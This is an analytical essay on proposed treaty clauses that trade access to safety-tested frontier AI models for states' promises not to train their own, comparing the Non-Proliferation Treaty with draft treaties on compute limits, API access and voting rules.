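# Treaty clauses that give states access to safety-tested frontier AI models in return for not building their own

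## What an access clause is and where the idea comes from

An access clause is a treaty provision that gives a state access to artificial intelligence (AI) models it did not build. In the simplest form, one state (the restraining state) promises not to train the most powerful kind of AI model. In return, another state (the supplying state), whose companies train such models, lets the first state use them once they have passed safety tests. Researchers on AI governance have discussed versions of this trade since at least 2023, mainly as an incentive for states to join an agreement on AI safety. They took its basic structure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

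### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached at the time. Models lose this status as the field advances. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wrote in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A vetted model has passed the safety tests that the agreement requires before anyone shares it.

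A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, describes them as the parameters that encode a system's core intelligence. Whoever holds the weights and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and copy it for others, and the original supplier cannot take it back. A supplier that instead provides access through an application programming interface (API) keeps the weights. A ministry's software sends a query over a network to the supplier's data centre, the model runs there, and only the answer travels back. The supplier can also read, filter or refuse what the ministry sends.

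*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks the inputs to AI, divides AI developers' computing capacity (compute) into research, training and inference. Training produces the model's weights, while inference runs the finished model and uses compute for every request. A promise of access is therefore worth little unless there is enough inference compute to handle the requests.

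A promise not to build frontier models also needs a measurable limit. This could be a compute threshold, a number of calculations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which an obligation applies. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) equates 10²³ FLOP with training costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, while *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the leading training run of 2025 at about $480 million. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would therefore cover a great many projects far from the frontier. A fixed threshold would also allow steadily better models over time, because the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, according to estimates cited by Ho and colleagues (2023).

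### Why access has become something to bargain with

Few states have enough chips to train a frontier model. According to a memo by Abecassis and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The memo also measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide roughly the same computing power. By their count, in October 2025 the United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 combined.

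These shares are rough. They rest on a database of chip clusters in which Epoch AI found about three-quarters of the computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China as of May 2025. The database can hold only a small part of the world's chips, since Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for AI research, puts global capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, used Epoch AI's data in its own charts and warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds. The undercount may be large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* separately estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and its median estimate of 660,000 is nearly three times the database's total for China.

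Using a second method, based on customs records and domestic production figures, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The two methods give a similar ranking but measure different things, so the gap between their estimates for China, 15 and 10 per cent, is not evidence that its share fell. The share left for all other countries matters more for an access clause than China's exact share, and it is under a fifth by either method.

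Companies hold most of this capacity. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A government that signs an access clause would therefore mostly be promising the use of capacity that companies own.

Cost is the other barrier. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to over $20 billion. They extrapolate from past growth rates and warn that this method may be unreliable. Their more durable point is that training costs the same however many people later use the model, while inference costs grow with the number of users. A supplier that has already paid for training can serve one more country for the cost of inference, and that country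 saves the whole cost of a training programme, so both sides can gain. The high cost of training also means that many states would be renouncing something they could never have afforded, which ought to reduce what a supplier will offer for the promise.

A state without frontier developers can still buy access to closed models, and most states already do so through ordinary commerce. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, checked the lists of supported countries in January 2025. They found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria, and that one or more of them excluded a few other states. A state can also download open-weight models or subsidise its own companies. Abecassis and colleagues judge that released open models trail closed ones by more than six months, although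 the same memo also says that some come within three months on certain capabilities. They think national companies stay behind the frontier and duplicate one another's infrastructure at great expense.

Such a state cannot make sure that the service continues. Abecassis and colleagues describe the choice as one between dependency and weakness. A state that adopts American or Chinese systems risks data theft, worse terms of trade and a possible cut-off, while one that holds back falls behind in its economy and defence. The exposure is worse in public services, because citizens cannot opt out of the tax office the way a firm can change suppliers. The memo argues for a fourth course, a joint development programme among middle-sized AI powers, so Abecassis and colleagues had reason to judge the alternatives harshly, but their description of the weak point in buying access is still hard to dispute.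 The US "AI diffusion rule" shows how quickly the terms can change. In its last days, the Biden administration sorted every country into three groups for the purchase of advanced chips and the storage of advanced model weights. In May 2025, a week before the rule was due to take effect, the Carnegie Endowment reported that the Trump administration intended to repeal it.

An access clause would be a form of buying access backed by a treaty commitment from the seller's government. Where states can already buy access to the models commercially, the clause adds little beyond that commitment.

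### The nuclear bargain

The model for such a commitment is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the parties extended indefinitely in 1995. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* gives the full text. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Under Article III, they accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and parties may supply them with nuclear material only under that inspection.

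Article IV holds the main return for this. Its first paragraph preserves an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as they keep to the ban on weapons. Its second obliges parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and obliges those in a position to do so to help develop peaceful uses in states without weapons, with due consideration for poorer regions. The article sets no quantity, price or date of delivery, and it names no body to rule on whether a supplier has done enough. (The states without weapons also obtained a promise, in Article VI, that all parties would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.)

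The parallel with AI is looser than its frequent use suggests. A state that joins the nuclear treaty gives up the bomb but keeps the right to build reactors. The treaty could separate peaceful technology from military technology in this way, but an AI access clause cannot, because the same frontier model can draft a ministry's software and look for weaknesses in a power grid. The clause has to separate using a model from making one, so a state must give up building the technology it will use.

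Article V is less famous than Article IV but closer to an access clause. In the 1960s governments seriously considered using nuclear explosions for civil engineering, and a nuclear device that digs a canal is physically a bomb. Article V promises states without weapons the benefits of such explosions on a non-discriminatory basis, through an international body on which they have adequate representation, at a charge that is as low as possible and excludes the cost of research and development. Articles I and II forbid anyone to hand over the device or control of it. To satisfy all three articles, the supplier must keep the device and perform the service itself, much as an AI developer keeps its model and provides access through an API. Unlike Article IV, Article V also includes a pricing rule and a channel of supply.

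### From reactors to models

"International Institutions for Advanced AI", a 2023 paper by Ho and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, applied the bargain to AI. It described four international institutions that governments might create. One of them, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or develops advanced AI and distributes it. The paper compared it to Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries, and to the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank. Its first purpose was to support development by serving languages that commercial models handle badly and offering prices that poor countries can pay. Its second purpose, which the paper introduced with "more speculatively", was to offer membership and access to safe technology as an incentive for countries to accept a governance regime. The paper's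 examples of what a country might accept in return were stricter regulation and limits on military AI, but did not include giving up frontier development.

They also saw the central difficulty, which is that weak models would give states little incentive to take part in the Collaborative, while strong ones may spread dangerous capabilities because they are general-purpose and easy to copy or imitate. To address this, they called for a clear mandate, members who understand the risks, and tight security around the model weights. Their proposal describes what would be needed but doesn't show that a body with many member states could keep to it.

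A year later, Cullen O'Keefe, a former OpenAI employee, included the idea in a set of three linked commitments for the United States and its allies. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) drew on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would regulate frontier AI at home. They would share the benefits of safe systems, above all with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also coordinate export controls and security rules so that non-members could not build or obtain high-risk models. Benefit-sharing would compensate states for the burden of regulation and non-proliferation. It could include subsidised access to deployed frontier models, inference capacity set aside for the recipient, help with adapting models to local needs, and cash. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of hardware and software.

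O'Keefe explains more precisely than Ho and colleagues how the trade could fail. A state that holds the shared assets itself, such as chips and model weights, can leave the agreement and keep them. Benefit-sharing must therefore be generous enough to attract states but also robust to their defection, and O'Keefe leaves open how to design it. The nuclear treaty offers little guidance, because Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice and no article deals with technology the party has already received. O'Keefe calls the analogy imperfect, chiefly because AI has a far wider range of harmless uses than enriched uranium, and notes that nuclear inspection took decades to mature.

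In Chips for Peace, too, a member may still train frontier models if it regulates them properly. Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), set out the stricter trade in 2025. Leading states could commit to sharing technology and profits with states behind them, so that those states gain more from cutting their own AI investment than from entering a risky race. By July 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had recommended a milder version to US policymakers, with no promise on either side, in which Washington would support access to AI applications abroad to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing capacity.

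### Three reasons to share

Dennis and colleagues describe three groups of motives among people who call for sharing AI. The first is development, meaning faster growth in poorer countries and a share of the gains for workers whom AI displaces. The second is technological self-determination, meaning a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests. The third is geopolitical, with a leading state sharing AI in return for adherence to safety standards, less racing, better collective defence against cyberattacks and pandemics, or diplomatic support against a rival.

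An access clause belongs to the third group and conflicts with the second, because a state that wants self-determination wants to be able to build its own models, and under the clause it must promise not to. Dennis and colleagues warn that a supplier could renege once the recipient relies on the supply, leaving the recipient worse off than if it had never joined. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a shorter summary by Clare, Manning and Dennis, adds that a leading state with geopolitical aims may see this dependence as an advantage.

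The clause fits more easily with the development motive, though it would favour different recipients. A development programme would start with the poorest countries, whereas a strategic trade would start with the states most able to build a frontier model, some of which are rich. Sharing technology also does not always reduce competition. Dennis and colleagues cite theoretical work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which some kinds of sharing narrow the gap between leader and follower, and so encourage a follower to compete when it would otherwise have stayed out. Access that teaches recipients how to build models would carry this risk, while access to finished models carries less of it, at least as long as the supplier keeps the weights.

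The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is in force, contains this bargain for nuclear technology. The nearest arrangements for AI in these surveys are looser. Ho and colleagues' 2023 survey of existing international bodies lists several that build consensus or set standards, but none that distributes access to AI. Dennis and colleagues point to two later national efforts: China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which names shared benefits among its principles, and the US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, which pledged $100 million for capacity-building and wider access in developing countries. Both are policy initiatives, which a later government can drop without breaching a treaty. Neither survey was a search of treaty law, and neither extends to 2026, so a binding access clause for AI could exist that they don't cover.

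## What the published drafts promise

Researchers and campaigners wrote most of the existing texts, as draft treaties for governments to use if they ever want one. The exact wording matters because an offer to share the benefits of AI can become several quite different obligations when written as a treaty article.

The earliest of the four drafts discussed here, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), has fourteen articles and would ban all AI systems above a compute threshold. Two others come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and its circle, who want governments to halt work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature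 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) reworked that draft as an agreement led by the United States and China. The most recent is the plain-English treaty at the end of *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. It would set up a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

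Two more works describe institutions without drafting treaty articles for them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes several institutions, including a non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips.

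| Text | Promise | Recipients | What they give in return | Force of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, Article VII | Measures to distribute the potential benefits of safe AI | The whole world | Nothing under this article; parties accept the general ban | "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith" |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Scientific results, later a share of economic gains | Signatories | A moratorium on advanced AI outside the consortium | Proposal only: "would" |
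| Belfield | Permission to import advanced chips; help with skills and computing | States that meet an international agency's safeguards | Regulation and monitoring of frontier AI | Proposal only: "would" for chips, "could" for help |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Permission to own and buy AI chips under monitoring | Parties | A halt to large training runs and to some research | "presumption of approval" for chip sales |
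| Scher and colleagues | The same permission | Parties | The same halt | "presumption of approval"; further inducements "could" follow |
| Forethought, summary | Cheap, restricted API access; AI trade; respect for sovereignty; equity | Non-members in good standing | An end to their own frontier training | "They receive" |
| Forethought, treaty text | Ability to buy API access to models the project has opened; AI products; profits; other commitments | Non-members in good standing | No unapproved training above a compute threshold, no attacks on members | "They receive", but for API access only an "ability to purchase" |

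### A duty to collaborate

Article VII of Miotti's draft is a single sentence in which each party undertakes to collaborate in good faith on setting up effective measures, so that potential benefits from safe AI systems reach the whole world. "Undertakes" is a strong verb in a treaty, but here it commits a state only to collaborate, which lawyers call an obligation of conduct rather than an obligation of result. A party that came to the talks and negotiated honestly would have kept its promise even if nobody ever received anything. Miotti summarizes the article slightly more generously, writing "the benefits" instead of "potential benefits".

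Article VII also does not distinguish suppliers from recipients. It places the same duty on every party, rich or poor, and because the benefits are to be shared worldwide, a state that refused to sign would receive them too. The article therefore gives no state a reason to join. Article IV of the nuclear treaty is vague, but it does separate states that give help from states that receive it.

Under the draft, states would have little to share in any case. Article II requires parties to prohibit the deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the moratorium threshold, as well as their development, so no state could lawfully lend a frontier model to another. States could share only weaker systems, at least until a future agency finds compelling evidence that it can build stronger ones safely and lifts the moratorium. The parties would still have to negotiate the creation of that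 agency. Article IV does mention API access, but as something that a state should be able to withdraw in an emergency.

### From cheap access to a right to buy

Of these six works, only Forethought's offers a state API access in return for giving up frontier training. The plan takes its structure from Intelsat, the international organisation for communications satellites. Founding members led by the United States would pay for the project and hold most of the equity. A country that stays outside but keeps to the limit on training is "in good standing", and the plan sets out the benefits it gets. These benefits are meant to help with enforcement by giving states that don't want to join a reason to respect minimal safety standards, and less reason to steal model weights or race.

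A summary table in the note lists four benefits: "cheap restricted API access", the ability to trade AI-related or AI-generated products, commitments not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty, and a share of equity. In the treaty text further down, the first benefit is instead the ability to purchase API access to models that the project has "chosen to make open-access".

The treaty text drops the word "cheap" and has no discount or price formula, nor anything like the pricing rule in Article V of the nuclear treaty. An ability to purchase is also much less than access, because the project must accept a country as a customer but can charge any price.

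The project alone now chooses the models. "Open-access" could mean that a model's weights are published or that the model is on general sale. It probably means general sale, because the draft treats the release of weights as a separate decision. On that reading, a state in good standing may buy what the project already sells to outsiders, and the project could open no models at all without breaking its promise.

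The second change is defensible, because a project that takes safety seriously can't promise today to sell models it hasn't yet built or tested, so it needs some power to hold a model back. That doesn't explain the loss of "cheap". The weaker wording may be an oversight. The note describes itself as work in progress and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and it never mentions the difference between its two versions. Its benefits article also begins with "Members that are in good standing", under a heading about non-members. Still, a government would be signing the treaty text, which contains the weaker promise.

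Some of the other benefits are set out in more detail. The summary's share of equity appears in the list of benefits as "a fraction of the profits", but the article on governance reserves 10 per cent of the equity for all countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. If 100 countries qualified, each would get 0.05 per cent from the equal half, and a country with a tenth of their combined population would get another 0.5 per cent. This is the only figure in any of the six schemes for what a state receives in return for not building its own frontier models. The equity would also slightly offset a high API price, because part of the project's profit would return to its customers' governments.

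The sovereignty commitment is broader in the treaty text than in the summary. It covers "any country's" sovereignty and adds a promise not to use AI to persecute people at home, though the draft doesn't make clear who gives the commitment. Protecting any country's sovereignty is an odd reward for good standing, since countries in bad standing would benefit too. The treaty text also promises a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", which the summary doesn't mention, but defines neither the share nor the resources.

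The package for non-members leaves out the ability to buy frontier chips (Nvidia's H100 or better), which the draft lists as an extra benefit for members. A non-member in good standing would have no assured supply of hardware for running its own model, so it would depend even more on the API. The treaty is also interim, with definitive terms to follow within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. The draft does not guarantee that the benefits would carry over.

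The ability to purchase gets most of its value from the penalty for losing it. Countries not in good standing lose all the listed benefits and all AI-related trade. The draft doesn't define "AI-related", so the term could cover a chatbot subscription or, on a broad reading, any product designed with AI.

### Keeping outsiders out

MIRI's two drafts contain no comparable offer. Every party, including the United States and China, would stop training large models, so no state would have a better model to supply. Existing models could keep running, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 that already exceeded their proposed training limit in mid-2025. Both preambles include the phrase "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI, which is modeled on the nuclear treaty's preamble. Article IV of the nuclear treaty then makes this an obligation, whereas the articles of the MIRI drafts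 move on to who may own chips.

Under Article I of both drafts, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article VI sets a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between parties and a presumption of denial for sales to non-parties. Non-parties would need authorisation even for other advanced chips, a category that starts at the 28-nanometre manufacturing process and so includes much more than AI hardware.

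A presumption of approval means that the treaty's agency needs a reason to block a sale to a member, but it doesn't oblige anyone to sell, at any price. A member with no chip industry and little money would be allowed to buy but unable to do so.

Safety is the first reason for excluding non-parties. According to the notes on Article VI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, parties accept the risks of chip manufacturing and large concentrations of chips only where there is monitoring, and the treaty does not provide for monitoring a non-party's chips. This makes the freedom to make and possess chips "without a protective response from other states" an incentive to join. In these drafts, a protective response can range from cyber sabotage to a military strike on AI hardware, so one benefit of membership is the safety of a state's own data centres.

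Under the articles as drafted, a non-party could still rent chips in member countries, where the agency monitors them, and use models through an API. According to the notes, parties could ban both "if need be". Without a ban, non-parties would have the same access to models as members, so the treaty would give a state that only wants to use AI very little reason to sign.

The safety argument for withholding chips is also hard to apply to APIs, because a model behind a member's API already runs on monitored chips. A ban on API access would mainly be a way to pressure non-members. Scher and colleagues at MIRI could reply that some future model might be dangerous merely to query, and they do warn that checking what a model is used for will become harder as models improve.

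Article XIII of both drafts covers testing. The agency evaluates models that members have trained within the limits, and may give governments a summary of the results. Under the same article, "Parties will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner grants it. Scher and colleagues don't explain this sentence in their notes, but it continues with a duty to protect sensitive information, so it is probably meant to stop safety inspections from becoming a way to obtain a rival's model, not to bar access generally. Even on this narrower reading, it matters for an access clause, because a model that passes the agency's tests remains under the control of its owner, which will often be a company.

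The supply terms in the later version, the November agreement, are mostly worse for a recipient than those in the book's draft. The book's draft would let member states contribute voluntarily to capacity-building, including beneficial uses of safe AI, but the agreement's budget article has no such provision. The agreement adds a power to cap annual production of AI chips, with room for replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications", but reserves none of the output for members that have few chips. It also adds remote deactivation as a possible way to police chip use. Because the United States and China would each have a veto over the technical body that approves chip transfers, either could hold up a delivery to another member.

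The agreement also changes many verbs to the present tense. For example, a party that "shall not develop" superintelligence in the book's draft "does not develop" it in the agreement. This may only be style, because other articles of the agreement still use "shall". But treaties usually use "shall" to mark a binding duty, so a careful negotiator would ask why it was removed.

In the essay before the treaty articles, Scher and colleagues suggest that reluctant states might join in return for "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use". They present this only as a possibility, using the word "could", and their next sentence is about economic sanctions.

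### Promise and exclusion compared

A state's reason to join is the gap between what members and outsiders can get. A treaty can widen that gap by promising more to members or by denying more to everyone else, and Forethought's draft does both. To keep its promises to members, the supplier has to give up something, such as computing capacity or revenue from a higher price. If it excludes outsiders, it loses sales to them, and the exclusion fails if another supplier makes those sales instead.

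The threat of losing access and the promise of getting it also influence different states. The main American chatbots were already unavailable in China and Russia in early 2025, so threatening to cut off countries like these achieves little, while a firm promise of access would be a real gain for them. A country that can already buy what it wants would take the threat seriously but gain little from the promise. A treaty that relied on exclusion alone would therefore offer the least to some of the states that most worry its drafters.

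The biggest difference appears when supply fails. Suppose a member's tax office runs on a foreign model, and the model's owner triples the price or leaves the market. The member could complain of a breach if the treaty promised access, but not under the MIRI drafts, where membership only exempts it from a ban on chip sales.

### Results or chips in place of models

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a consortium called MAGIC. Signatories would prohibit advanced AI everywhere except in the consortium's own facility, and the consortium would distribute the benefits equitably among them. The first benefits would be scientific results, such as successors to AlphaFold (an AI system that predicts protein structures) and medical advances like a cure for cancer. The consortium would check these outputs for danger before releasing them.

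Sharing results avoids many of the difficulties of sharing a model. The recipient sends no queries for the supplier to read, and the supplier has no inference compute to ration. The authors point out that once a result exists, giving it to one more country costs almost nothing. But the consortium chooses the questions, so a ministry that wanted help with its own software or in its own language would have to wait. Results are also hard to keep from outsiders. A published cure would reach countries that never signed, which would weaken it as a reward for signing.

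General-purpose systems would come later, if the consortium found them safe enough. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that these systems could automate a large fraction of economic work. They write that the gains would have to be distributed equitably but don't describe how. In a footnote, they suggest a possible "compute bank", a central store of computing power that others could use remotely while the consortium monitored them. They argue that economic benefits and greater safety would be reason enough to join, though most members would take part only in the moratorium and not in the most advanced research. The plan also includes export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment for non-signatories and for signatories that break the rules.

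Belfield's proposal centres on chips. His International AI Agency would both promote peaceful uses and inspect them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, and one of its three tasks would be promoting "frontier AI research, access and benefit-sharing". He suggests this could include help with skills and computing infrastructure, and joint projects that use AI for public goods. He also cites French proposals of the time for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. All of these would help countries use or develop AI, but none is a promise of access to a particular model.

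The firmer part of Belfield's plan is the Secure Chips Agreement, his "NPT for AI". Only states that comply with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. They would have to regulate frontier models and submit to monitoring, but not renounce the models. Belfield considers chip access a key incentive because states need the chips for both frontier training and large-scale inference.

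An access clause couldn't offer advanced chips as a reward unchanged, because a state with enough of them could break its promise not to build its own frontier models. The MIRI drafts have the same problem and rely on monitoring to confirm that members' chips run existing models and don't train large new ones. Forethought's draft avoids it by reserving frontier chips for members.

### The terms that every text leaves blank

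Early drafts can be expected to leave gaps. MIRI points out that the nuclear treaty left the details of inspection to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it marks many places where an annex would have to follow. Yet the restrictions are already specific. The draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, gives states 120 days to register such clusters, and requires 14 days' notice of chip transfers. Its bracketed notes call for annexes on chip definitions, production monitoring and the destruction of old hardware, but not on the supply of AI models.

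None of the drafts specifies how many queries or how much inference compute states would get, even in the loose form that O'Keefe had suggested. The only mention of price is the word "cheap", which was not carried over into Forethought's treaty text. The drafts also set no minimum quality, so a project could satisfy all of them by selling its customers a model several generations old.

None of the drafts connects safety testing to the supply of models. Forethought's preamble defines a safe model as one that developers have tested extensively and that can't help anyone carry out catastrophic plans, but no article obliges the project to share a model that meets the definition. The drafts also don't specify what a recipient may do with a model or whether the supplier may read the recipient's queries. The confidentiality rules in the MIRI drafts cover only what the agency learns through inspections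 and reports, so they would not protect a ministry's queries from the company that hosts its model.

Finally, no draft sets a notice period before supply stops or a remedy if it stops wrongly. Under Forethought's text, a country that breaks its commitments loses every benefit at once, but the project faces no penalty for breaking its own. The text lists enforcement of the project's agreements as a major decision, so a country that had lost access would have to complain to the project's own shareholders, among whom the United States holds 52 per cent.

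## What a state must give up, and who decides that it qualifies

A state gets access by giving up some kind of AI development, so the agreement has to define what the state must stop doing and name someone to judge whether it has stopped. Miotti and Forethought both propose that states promise to limit training compute, but Forethought's limit is a thousand times higher than Miotti's.

### Where the limit falls

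Miotti's limit starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit. The draft also bans the use of models above the limit, so a state that signed would have had to switch off a model its citizens were already using. Weaker models could still be shared, but anyone who develops or uses one above 10²¹ FLOP must show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security rules, risk assessments and outside audits.

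Models below a fixed limit would still improve over time, but Miotti expects the parties to cancel out this improvement by lowering the limit at yearly conferences. That makes sense for a moratorium, but a state that gave up building its own models could then not expect better ones later.

Forethought's limit is 10²⁷ FLOP. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for any model was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Every known model was then below the limit, so a state could have promised to respect it without cancelling any projects. That was unlikely to last. If training costs grow as Abecassis and colleagues project, frontier models would pass the limit during 2026 even if computing became no cheaper.

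A rough calculation shows how much the two promises differ for a state outside the United States and China. If an H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak and a training run achieves 40 per cent of this, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Many companies and some universities could do this. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take a year with all 79,000 H100-equivalents that Abecassis and colleagues counted in the six G7 members other than the United States training one model together. Their count misses many chips, so the true time would be shorter, but most states have far less hardware than Japan or Germany and would give up nothing in practice by accepting the higher limit.

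The lower compute limit requires states to give up something substantial, but it also binds suppliers under Miotti's draft, which leaves them little to offer in return. A clause can avoid this by setting the limit for restraining states separately from the rules on what may be shared. Forethought's draft does so in effect, since its joint project may train models above the limit and sell the results to countries that may not. A treaty could then lower the recipients' limit to, say, 10²⁵ FLOP without making the shared models worse.

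They would also have to settle who can change the limit. Forethought leaves this to the project and doesn't list it as a major decision, so it would need only a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. The proposal mentions the power to change the limit only under members' duties. The test for non-members uses the same figure, 10²⁷, but doesn't say that it can be changed. If a lower limit did apply to non-members, a country could lose its good standing over a training run that was permitted when it began. A clause could prevent this by requiring notice of new limits and applying them only to runs that begin later.

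### What a limit on training runs misses

A state can obtain a strong model without a large training run of its own, for example by fine-tuning (further training) an existing one. Suppose a company abroad publishes the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a restraining state adds 2 × 10²⁶ of its own. Training the resulting model took 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total, but neither developer exceeded the 10²⁷ limit alone. Forethought's draft doesn't mention fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the state has broken its promise.

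The obvious remedy is to count all the compute that went into a model, whoever paid for it. But then a health ministry would be in breach if it used a trivial amount of compute to adapt a model already above the limit to a local language. The clause would need to allow small additions, perhaps up to a percentage of the original training compute. The problem is less pressing if restraining states get only API access, because any fine-tuning then happens on the supplier's machines.

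API access still allows distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. The new model can be much smaller than the original and still do well on the tasks it has copied, so training it may take far less compute than any limit allows. An access clause makes this easier by supplying the original model. Miotti's draft partly addresses the danger by banning human-level AI regardless of compute, and it leaves each state free to add rules based on test scores or dangerous capabilities. Under Forethought's draft, a member that wants to train above the limit must accept checks that the new model can't meaningfully automate AI research, but non-members face no capability test. A ban on training with the supplied model's outputs would formally prohibit distillation, but it would also give the supplier a reason to monitor the recipient's queries.

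In Forethought's wording, a country in good standing must not have tried to train a large model "themselves". A country with cheap electricity could therefore rent data centres to a foreign company for a training run and argue that it had trained nothing. A government could also argue that a private company at home, and not the country, did the training. Miotti's draft leaves much less room for either argument, because a state undertakes to prohibit civilian as well as military development and to report large concentrations of hardware.

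In November 2026, the United States tried to close a similar gap in its export controls with a rule to stop companies headquartered in China and other "countries of concern" from using advanced American chips in third countries' data centres (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The rule applies based on the company's nationality, wherever the chips are. An access clause would need to cover both territory and nationality, so a restraining state would have to refuse large training runs on its soil and stop its own companies from renting chips for them abroad.

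### Who judges good standing

To pass Forethought's test, a country must have "verifiably" not tried to train above the limit without permission, and it must not have engaged in "cyber attacks or other aggressive action" against members.

The first part is in principle a question of fact. The word "verifiably" seems to put the burden of proof on the country, but the draft sets up no inspections that would let a non-member meet it. A state with almost no AI chips could prove its case easily, but one with several large data centres would have to show what it had not used them for, which is hard without an inspector both sides trust.

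The second part has little to do with restraint in AI. The draft doesn't define "aggressive action", so a majority might apply it to espionage or a trade embargo, and it sets no date after which old offences stop counting. It also protects only members, so a non-member that attacked another non-member would keep its good standing.

The draft treats deciding whether a non-member is in good standing as a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the vote. Votes are allocated according to equity. The United States holds 52 per cent, the other eight founders hold 15 per cent between them, countries in good standing hold 10 per cent, and later buyers can acquire the remaining 23 per cent. Companies may buy equity but cannot vote with it. The draft doesn't explain what happens to their share of the vote, which matters a great deal.

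The natural reading is that votes are counted only among those entitled to vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only the other 77 points of equity would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of them, or 67.5 per cent, which is just over two-thirds, so it could decide alone which countries qualify. This would be true only if companies held at least 22 of the 23 points.

It is also unclear whether countries in good standing can vote with their 10 per cent. The rule that votes follow equity suggests they can, but the draft lists influence over decisions as an extra benefit for members, which suggests they cannot. If they cannot, the United States could decide alone once companies held 12 points.

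| Who votes | Who holds the 23 points | Points that carry votes | US share of the vote | What the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members and countries in good standing | Countries | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 more points |
| Members and countries in good standing | Companies | 77 | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Members only | Countries | 90 | 57.8% | 8 more points |
| Members only | Companies | 67 | 77.6% | Nothing |

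The division of votes may matter most at the start. Later buyers acquire their equity in stages, so at first nobody holds those 23 points. If unsold equity carries no vote, the United States begins with at least 67.5 per cent of the votes. It would have 77.6 per cent for the first rulings on good standing, before any country has qualified for part of the reserved 10 per cent.

Forethought probably didn't intend this. The summary of the plan gives the United States "52% of votes", which would be a fixed share, and describes the rule for major decisions as a meaningful constraint on American power. For those decisions, the summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree. There are nine founders, so the United States would need the agreement of at least five others, whatever its share of the vote. The treaty text in the appendix omits this requirement. A government that cared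 about the constraint should insist on restoring the requirement and adding a sentence that fixes the total number of votes.

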